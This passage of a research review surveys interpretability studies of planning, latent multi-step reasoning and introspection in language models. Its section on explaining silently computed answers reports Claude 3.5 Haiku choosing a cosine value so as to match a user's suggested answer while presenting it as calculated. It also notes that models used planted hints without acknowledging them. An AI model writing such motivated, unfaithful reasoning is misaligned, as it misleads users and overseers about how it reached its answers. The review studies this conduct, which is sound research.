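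The main experiments used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four instruction-tuned and four base. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers tried many layers and probe sizes and reported the best combination. They excluded responses that gave the animal or the answer at the start, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the first token.

The probes beat chance on all six tasks. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the true values in tuned models and less strongly in base models. Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another, though less well. Within each model family, larger models gave better results.

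Much of this could come from the prompt, even if the model has not decided anything about its answer in advance. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" usually gets a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and harder maths problems take more steps. A probe could detect the kind of question and predict what answers to such questions are usually like. This would also explain why the probes transfer between collections, since hard problems take more steps in all of them. Dong and colleagues compare their classifiers with chance, but a better baseline would be a classifier given only the text of the prompt.

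They also followed two of the tasks through the response. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they interpret as a model outlining its response, then attending to local wording, then completing the plan. But a plan could persist through the dip at the prompt's positions, where later positions can retrieve it through attention, while the states in the middle of a sentence mostly concern the next few words.

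Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens before answering. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the true lengths. The tuned models' estimates were only slightly better, and much worse than the probes' predictions. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their responses than they can explicitly access.

The comparison gives the probes an advantage, however, because they were trained on many examples labelled with the true lengths and the tuned models were not. The researchers also compared each estimate with the length of an answer from a separate run, in which the model was not asked to estimate anything. A person can plan a short reply without being able to say how many syllables it will have, so a model's poor token counts are only weak evidence that it lacks access to its plan.

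### Upcoming paragraphs

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to decode whole upcoming paragraphs. They count a model as planning at a given scale if information about text at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it, whatever the mechanism. They took activations from Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs. To decode them, they either inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write, or used a linear map to convert them into a vector that a separate network turns into text.

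They then measured how similar each decoded paragraph was to the one the model had actually written, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| What the decoder had to work with | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt only | 0.20 |
| Activations inserted into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

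By this measure, the activations at the break are about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. Five tokens often reveal the topic, and the linear map seems to have recovered mostly the topic. A language model acting as judge found that 76 percent of the map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3 percent shared moderately detailed facts with the original. Inserting the activations recovered such facts in 15 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for the first five tokens.

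Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from activations at the end of the prompt. They mostly recovered its general subject, but the prompts already included a title and a list of topics.

To find out when information about an upcoming paragraph appears in Gemma 2 9B, they used pairs of paragraphs on different topics. They inserted activations from tokens around the paragraph break into a blank prompt and compared the text the model generated with the second paragraph. The similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model forms its plans just in time. But the method might miss an earlier plan, because activations from the middle of a sentence will tend to make the model finish that sentence, even if they also hold information about the next paragraph.

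### Information that a model doesn't use

Hanna and Ameisen argue against treating decodable information as evidence of planning. In their example, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe trained on many such sequences could learn to predict from the state at 6 that the model will write 14 four numbers later, even though the model need not represent 14 until it reaches 12.

A probe can also find information that is present but has no effect on the output. To test for this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment. They gave models 1,000 story openings, asked for one more sentence with a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. For Llama-3 8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt achieved an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result. F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, and random guessing among four equally common animals would score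 about 0.25. Two Qwen-3 models scored nearly as high, and the others scored below 0.5.

Next, they paired prompts that had led to different animals and replaced the last token's activations at every layer in one run with those from the other. If that token held the choice of animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model they patched, and usually the animal did not change.

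This is good evidence that the model doesn't plan at the last token, but it might store a choice somewhere else. It could still attend to the original story opening. If a story about a pond makes "frog" likely, a probe can read that from the last token's activations while the model itself attends to "pond".

Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before each animal do little to lead up to it. In one sentence, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but many other animals could be small and curious. Even if the model had chosen "fox" early, the choice had little influence on the words before "fox".

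### The rhyme signal at the line break

Ma and Rui ran probes and interventions on the same models, so they could compare where information about a rhyme is present with where the model uses it. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They first tested how far ahead a linear probe can predict tokens in ordinary text. They had models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and trained probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

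Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the main test, and each model wrote its own second line. The probes had to predict that line's rhyming word, an average of about eight tokens after the line break. At the line break, they did far better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead had done on ordinary text.

The probes were also more accurate at the line break than one token later. In ordinary text, a probe gets more accurate as it approaches its target, so a drop right after the line break suggests that the rhyme information is concentrated at the line break. Ma and Rui measured this drop by subtracting the accuracy at the first word of the second line from the accuracy at the line break, using the layer where the difference was largest. In Gemma-3, the drop grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also showed a clear drop,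 but the results for models of up to 8 billion parameters in those families were compatible with no drop.

The ordinary-text control shows that probes don't predict distant words everywhere, but it doesn't control for how predictable the target word is. When the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", "night" is a good guess for the end of the second. Even if the state at the line break contains only the sound of "fright", a probe trained on 1,000 couplets could learn which words usually rhyme with that sound, much as it could learn that 14 comes four numbers after 6 when counting by twos. Ma and Rui raise a related possibility, that attention copies the sound to the line break but no later computation uses it.

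### Which models depend on the line break

Ma and Rui tested whether later computation uses the rhyme information by patching activations between couplets with different rhymes. In one pair, the first line ends with "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear", and the second line begins "and hoped that". If the model processes the "fright" version with activations from the "fear" version and then writes "someone would appear", the patch has changed the rhyme.

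There were five such pairs, with 20 samples for each. The table gives the percentage of redirected rhymes when Ma and Rui patched all layers at one token:

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

No other model exceeded 7 percent at the line break. So although a probe can read rhyme information there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B, that information has almost no effect on the rhyme. These models instead use the last word of the first line. This is the clearest demonstration in the planning literature that a model may not use information a probe can decode.

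Patching one layer at a time shows how Gemma-3-27B is different. In early layers, replacing the state at the last word redirects the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stops working, and replacing the state at the line break starts to work, peaking at 63 percent at layer 33. The model may have already copied the sound to the line break by then, so changing the last word has no effect. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff, and they found the same shift with steering.

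The 63 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78 percent and a range of 40 to 90 percent across the five pairs, but the difference from the other models is too large for this to matter much. The line break may not be essential even in Gemma-3-27B, since Maar and colleagues found that the model still rhymed well when it couldn't attend to that token. Gemma-3-27B also may not be the only open model that uses the line break, since steering there also affects Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

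The experiment supports forward planning of a rhyme sound. It doesn't show that the model prepared for the rhyme, because the second line's first words were already in place. It also doesn't show that the model planned a specific word, because Ma and Rui scored only whether the ending rhymed.

### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word of the first line. Head 4 in layer 30 gives that word about 99 percent of its attention, and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 give it about 97 and 95 percent. Head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28 are the other two in the top five.

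Patching any single head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together redirected almost no rhymes. Patching all five redirected 46 percent of them.

A head's output at the line break can also include information from other tokens. To isolate what the heads carry from the last word, Ma and Rui ran the original couplet with only that word's state replaced and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a second run of the original couplet, leaving everything else unchanged. The five heads now redirected 57 percent of rhymes, which is 90 percent of the peak of 63 percent reached by replacing the whole state at a single layer.

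Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLP outputs at the line break. The five heads also fit the layer-by-layer results, since they read the last word at about the depth where it loses its influence. Both findings support the proposed route, but the exact number of heads is less certain because Ma and Rui ranked heads by attention alone and used only five pairs of couplets. Adding more heads also made the patch less effective, with a rate of 32 percent for the top fifteen.

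All these experiments insert a different rhyme. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the state at the line break might matter only when an experimenter replaces it, and suggest further tests of whether the model uses it in normal operation. One such test would remove the rhyme information from the line break without replacing it, and check whether the model rhymes less often.

### Answers decoded before a chain of thought

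Several studies from 2026 probe models that write out their reasoning, to test whether the answer is already present before the reasoning starts. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, probes could predict a multiple-choice answer before the model explained it, but those explanations were only about a sentence long.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can write for much longer. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, probes predicted the model's final answer with accuracy well above chance (28 percent) while it was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the answer became decodable far more gradually. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model needs its written reasoning on hard questions. That is plausible, but the probes were trained on MMLU, so some of the difference may come from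 applying them to a different dataset.

If "yes" were always option A, a probe could also appear to predict the answer while only detecting a preference for the letter. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this by randomising which letter goes with which answer. It computes a direction **w** = **μ**_yes − **μ**_no, where **μ**_yes and **μ**_no are the average activations just before the reasoning begins, over questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no" respectively. It then uses the cosine similarity between **w** and the activation for a new question as the prediction.

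Other results suggest that models decide less in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) concludes from its probes that the internal states during a chain of thought mainly support the next step, with little sign of a plan for the whole argument. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can abstain from acting and includes a text-only baseline, which the study of whole responses lacked. Scores give the chance that a probe or classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The text-only classifier scored 0.631. Probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at three points in the first three quarters of the reasoning, which is within the margin of error of the text-only score. At the end of the reasoning, they scored 0.976.

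*Why2Speak* points out that activations at the end of a chain of thought may contain information copied from the reasoning, so the high final score doesn't show that the model had decided before it reasoned. Only the earlier probes can test for a prior decision, and here they showed no sign of one.

The best causal evidence for early decisions concerns tool use, where a model chooses whether to call an outside program. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) decoded this choice with high confidence before the model acted on it, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations along the direction that represents the decision reversed its behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the model's written reasoning often justified the new choice. An early state can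 therefore control both the decision and the reasons the model gives for it, though in some cases steering rarely changed the decision.

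## Answering two-step questions without written steps

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model needs two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. If it has to answer without a chain of thought, it can only combine them in its activations. Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning and call the unwritten middle item, here Texas, the bridge entity.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model first identified Texas. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so the model might have learned to connect them directly.

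### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their attribution graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together promote "Austin". In the shortcut, the Dallas features promote "Austin" without going through Texas.

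To check the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and Haiku named the capital of a different state. Suppressing the capital-promoting features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Haiku therefore seems to identify the state separately from working out what the question asks about it.

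The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The text still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut should have favoured "Austin".

This is good evidence that Haiku can get from a state to its capital internally. It is weaker evidence of how much the ordinary answer depends on that route, because a strong intervention could override a shortcut that normally contributes heavily to the answer. The swaps that needed larger injections all involved places that aren't US states.

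### Earlier evidence from open models

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had already looked for the two steps in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first step, they took the model's state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into token probabilities, as the model does with its final state. The recall score at layer *l* is

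log softmax(LayerNorm(**x**ₗ) W_U), read at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

where **x**ₗ is the residual stream and W_U is the matrix that turns the final state into scores for each token. They then changed the song to one by another singer, such as "Thriller". If the model identifies the singer internally, the score should be higher with "Superstition". In the 7-billion-parameter model, this happened in up to 71 percent of cases, depending on the layer, where chance is 50 percent.

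To test the second step, the researchers altered the activations to raise the recall score. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened about 60 percent of the time. Both steps succeeded in about 40 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

On average, the evidence is fairly strong for the first step and modest for the second. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second. Results also varied widely by prompt type. For up to 23 percent of the types, evidence for the full two-step route appeared in more than 80 percent of cases.

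Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason why the second step so often fails. They tested six open models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out what an internal state represents, they inserted it into another prompt that leads the model to describe an entity. In 41 to 78 percent of cases, they could decode the bridge entity (John Lennon in this example) at the last token of the song title or its equivalent, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last token of the prompt. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5 when the model answered correctly.

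If a model identifies John Lennon at layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife at layer 10, it cannot look that fact up, because information only moves up through the layers. Consistent with this, when LLaMA 3 8B had stored both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge appeared later, at layer 11.9. But this pattern held in only four of the six models. In the other two, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures.

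A more direct test was to copy a state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, which gives the model more layers to process it. For up to 66 percent of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This suggests that many failures happen because the model runs out of layers. But the figure counts a question as corrected if any pair of layers works, so it overstates how many failures a single procedure could correct if it were applied to every question.

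Longer questions may not follow this order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded states from GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3, they could decode the final answer at the end of the prompt from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge, at the name the question starts from, only from layer 5.6. They suggest that models recall many related facts early and select among them later, instead of completing one step before starting the next. An early answer might also be a good guess from the question's wording. They found no such reversal on two-step questions, so Biran and colleagues' account of those may still be right.

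### Testing with invented facts

All these studies use real facts, which makes shortcuts hard to exclude. A model might connect Scarlett Johansson with the United States because both appear in the same training texts, without working out where the Olympics took place in the year she was born. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues leave out questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training. But training collections are so large that it is hard to be sure no such questions remain.

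In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024, since revised) avoid the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional people and cities. For example, a model learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question was where Russ's spouse was born.

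There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-step question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The other 243, which the researchers used for the test, appeared only as single facts. The models could recall these facts and combine them in a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct city was no more probable than a city taken from another test question.

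The results changed when the models encountered the facts in other ways:

| Where the model got the two facts | Result without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from original training | About 20 percent correct |

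Success with facts from the same document may not require two steps, because a model that sees Russ and Showing together can learn to connect them directly. The best evidence of latent reasoning is in the last row, where Llama 3 8B learned facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then had to name the creator of her favorite language. Nadia is fictional, so no text could have connected her with Scala's creator. The model knew the second fact only about 65 percent of the time, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

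Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because the facts were in the wrong layers. They trained the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first fact for each question and the higher layers on the second, which should guarantee a usable order. The model still failed. They point out that if order were the only problem, the model should still answer about half of the questions correctly by luck. The timing problem that Biran and colleagues describe can therefore be only part of the explanation.

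In another attempt, they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones. They suspect the difficulty comes from the form in which the model represents the bridge entity. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. A state suited to writing the name may not work for looking up a fact about Hay.

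Small models sometimes make errors that fit this idea. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts. The models recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only about half of the chains correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge itself, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. They had apparently completed the first step and gave its result as the answer.

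### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts, along with two-step questions that used only 95 percent of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions when both facts came from the 95 percent. With more training, it also improved on questions whose first fact came from the other 5 percent. Its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from that 5 percent.

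The researchers traced the failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. By about layer 5, the model has found the answer to a one-step question, so the layers above only have to convert it into an output. A linear map could reproduce almost everything those layers did with single facts, but not what they did with two-step questions. For a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up another fact about the bridge found by layer 5. They had learned to do this only for facts that had been used as a second step in training.

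Balesni and colleagues' test chains meet this condition for failure, since their second facts had never served as a second step. The model may have succeeded with Scala because it had already needed to use facts about programming languages this way to predict ordinary text. This is a guess, because nobody knows which combinations occurred in Llama's training data.

Zhang and colleagues then made the network run the same four layers twice, so the second step could use the same stored facts as the first. On questions whose second fact came from the 5 percent, accuracy rose to 84–97 percent with the original architecture and to 62–79 percent on facts written in natural language.

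Repeating layers isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a looped model on far fewer two-step examples, about two per single fact instead of about seven. Both this model and an ordinary one correctly answered at most 1.2 percent of questions whose bridge had never served as a bridge in training. Zhang and Chen then designed three models that pass the bridge to the second run in the same form as an input word. Two of them answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict the answer.

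But language models are trained to predict every token, and under that training one of the two successful designs failed completely. The other reached an average accuracy of 78 percent and then declined. The first failed because of a conflict at one position. In "a's mother's birthplace is", the model could identify the mother at the second "'s", but it was also trained to predict "birthplace" there. When Zhang and Chen removed only that prediction target from the two-step sentences, the design reached 81 to 98 percent, though its accuracy later fell again.

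Wu and colleagues used their myopic models to study the same kind of competition, in which the state at one position can help predict either the next token or a later one. A small network may not have room for both, but a large model has much more capacity, so the conflict may matter less.

### Recent models without a chain of thought

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, with written reasoning turned off. They built chains from real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and used a chain only if the model could answer each step on its own. In their main comparison of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, accuracy from memory was 37 to 64 percent on two-step chains and at most 12 percent on chains of four or more.

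The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues replaced the names with invented ones so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 distracting chains. The models still correctly answered at least 94 percent of questions with up to three steps. With more steps, accuracy fell even for the best model, Kimi, which scored 81 percent at four steps and 29 percent at six.

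One likely reason for the difference is that the bridge appears as a word in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to turn an internal output back into an input.

Facts in the prompt don't help every model this much. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters after their initial training. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of the other three, so guessing would score 33 percent. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. *ImplicitHop* includes much larger models with further training, but neither study can separate the effects of size and training.

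Detkov and colleagues tested no closed models, but Balesni and colleagues compared leading models on real-world questions from Biran and colleagues' collection. They found a gap between answers with and without a chain of thought, which may be shrinking as models grow. Because the questions used real facts, some of the improvement could come from models remembering whole answers better.

### Whether a silent step is a plan

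The Dallas experiment is good evidence of silent reasoning, but it doesn't test planning. The Texas features guide Haiku's answer, but they don't represent a word that Haiku is going to write. Haiku does write "Austin", but as the very next token, so there are no words in between for a plan to shape. Hanna and Ameisen require a planned word to be at least two tokens away.

In Hanna and Ameisen's example "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin that forms before the model writes "is" could count as forward planning but probably not as backward planning, because "is" is the obvious next word whatever the capital. An experimenter could check this by suppressing that representation and measuring the probability of "is", which should hardly change.

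A sentence can also require both silent reasoning and planning. To complete "The animal that symbolises Abraham Lincoln's party is" with "an elephant", a model must first identify the Republican Party, an intermediate fact that it never writes. Then it must represent "elephant" early enough to choose "an". That representation works as a plan if it helps to select the article. Replacing the model's representation of the Republican Party with one of the Democratic Party should produce "a donkey". But that change alone wouldn't show whether the party or the animal representation selected the article, so the experimenter would also have to change the animal while leaving the party fixed.

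A model can use the same intermediate fact to produce many different outputs. Anthropic uses the name "J-space" for a set of representations inside Claude. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, so the active representation doesn't commit the model to writing "Paris" or "euro".

The two processes may still use similar mechanisms. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) reports attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model that carry a bridge entity into the final answer. In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads carry a rhyme sound to the line break. In both cases, a head moves information to a position where later computation can use it, so finding such a head is not enough to identify a plan.

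Silent reasoning could also be part of planning, as when a model chooses the first step of a path through a graph by working back from the destination. This fits well with Hanna and Ameisen's general description of planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal. The intermediate points are steps towards an output, unlike Texas, which is only the state that contains Dallas.

*ImplicitHop* includes a similar test. The models received a list of links among 50 to 60 points and had to name a point exactly two links from a starting point. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly named a direct neighbour almost every time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. This is surprisingly poor compared with their results on chains of facts in the prompt. A question about a chain specifies which link to follow at each step, whereas here the model has to choose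 a route and check that no shorter one exists.

If models struggle to search even two links ahead, they probably can't work out long plans that require such a search without writing anything down. They may still be able to make simpler plans silently, such as choosing a rhyme, which may need only one or two steps. Balesni and colleagues also caution that how well models combine trivia from memory may be a poor guide to how well they do the reasoning that matters most for AI safety, where the relevant facts may already be in the prompt.

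None of these experiments tests whether a model represents itself as the one reasoning. The Texas features stand for a place, and Haiku could use them to reach "Austin" without representing that it is answering a question.

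## How models explain answers they worked out silently

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it reaches the answer, then asked it how it had done the sum. Haiku described a different method from the one they had found.

### Two routes to 95

To learn what the features involved in addition respond to, the researchers recorded their activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to numbers of roughly a certain size, and others to numbers with a certain last digit.

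The attribution graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates another for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

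When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They computed a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku had not switched to the school method.

Its explanation is partly right, because Haiku does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the graph contains no carried 1, and the explanation leaves out the estimate. The transcoder misses some of the computation, so Haiku might also carry a 1 in a way the graph doesn't capture. Still, evidence from another task supports the route for the last digit. The same lookup feature is active when Haiku predicts the year in certain journal citations, which requires adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995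 to 1998.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation is wrong because Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training strengthened whatever computation produced correct sums, while Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying. Ordinary next-token training never compares a model's explanation with its computation, so an explanation gets a low loss if it resembles what a person would write, even if the model used another method.

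The architecture doesn't rule out a better explanation, because attention can still draw on the states that helped produce 95 while Haiku writes its explanation. Training could therefore teach a model to use those states when it describes its method, but training it to imitate people's explanations does little to teach this.

The question was also ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" may want a method the class can check. Haiku may have given that kind of justification, which would make its answer a poor test of what it can report about its own processing.

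### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Haiku explained how it did the addition after it had answered. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku wrote out its steps before giving the answer, and those steps misrepresented how it was reaching that answer.

The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. The attribution graph traces the 0.8 to the 4 in the user's message and to the upcoming multiplication by 5. Haiku had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the user's answer.

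Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku away from 0.8, which suggests that 0.8 wasn't just a rough estimate of the actual cosine, about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's steps consistently led to the new number. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku always calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

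Haiku's activations show that it chose 0.8 in the cosine solution in order to reach 4, although the text presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation that then leads to 4. This is backward planning, like mentioning a storm so that a line can end on "near". Checking the multiplication wouldn't reveal the plan, since 5 × 0.8 is 4.

The target number is in the prompt, though, so *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* would leave such a case unclassified. The "4" features may represent only what the user wrote, not what Haiku is going to write. The division by 5 is harder to explain this way, because dividing makes sense only if a multiplication is coming. The graph also can't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion. There is no evidence that Haiku represented itself as misleading the user, and a model can leave a plan out of its text without trying to hide it.

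*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that other models also used hints that researchers had planted in their prompts but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

If Haiku had carried the 1, its explanation would have been true, but any model that knows school arithmetic could have written the same sentence after seeing "36 + 59 = 95". A true report therefore doesn't show that a model has information about its own processing. The usual control is to give a second model the same text and the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model describes itself more accurately than the second model describes it, the first may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks.

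In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation. In their example, a person who learns of their fever from a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else who saw the reading could also report the fever.

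Song and colleagues applied this to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks tokens. An earlier study had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated it with four GPT and Gemini models, but sometimes asked for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either. They seem to have judged from the style of the sentence, as an outsider would.

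### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got better results when they trained models to predict their own behaviour. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of what the model would write next. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of Llama's, then tested both on new kinds of prompt. They also did the reverse, with GPT-4o as the model to be predicted.

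| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% |

On short answers, each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

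Binder and colleagues then took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't train it to predict its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often.

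Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then report the second character, "u". This would be latent two-hop reasoning, with "Fuji" as the bridge entity. It would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A model can't generate a whole review in its layers before answering. It wouldn't need to generate a whole story to name the main character if it had already chosen the name and could report that choice.

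A model can predict its answer by simulating itself, but this doesn't reveal how it reaches that answer. Haiku could predict this way that it would answer 95 without getting any information about the estimate near 92. The last row of the table is closer to the cosine example because it concerns whether outside pressure will change an answer. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o on that question.

### Whether a similar model would do as well

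A model might predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than any other model does. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to remove this advantage by including very similar models among the 21 open models they tested. The models had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and some differed only in the random seed used in training.

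For two versions of a sentence, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's internal preference as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to each version. They also asked the model which version was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If models have privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model.

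The researchers found no such advantage after accounting for similarity. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated and internal preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even on random sequences of words, which have no correct next word that could make the models agree.

Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity in this way. A model closely related to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did. That would count against Llama having information that no other model could have, but not against self-simulation, because a closely related model could run nearly the same computation.

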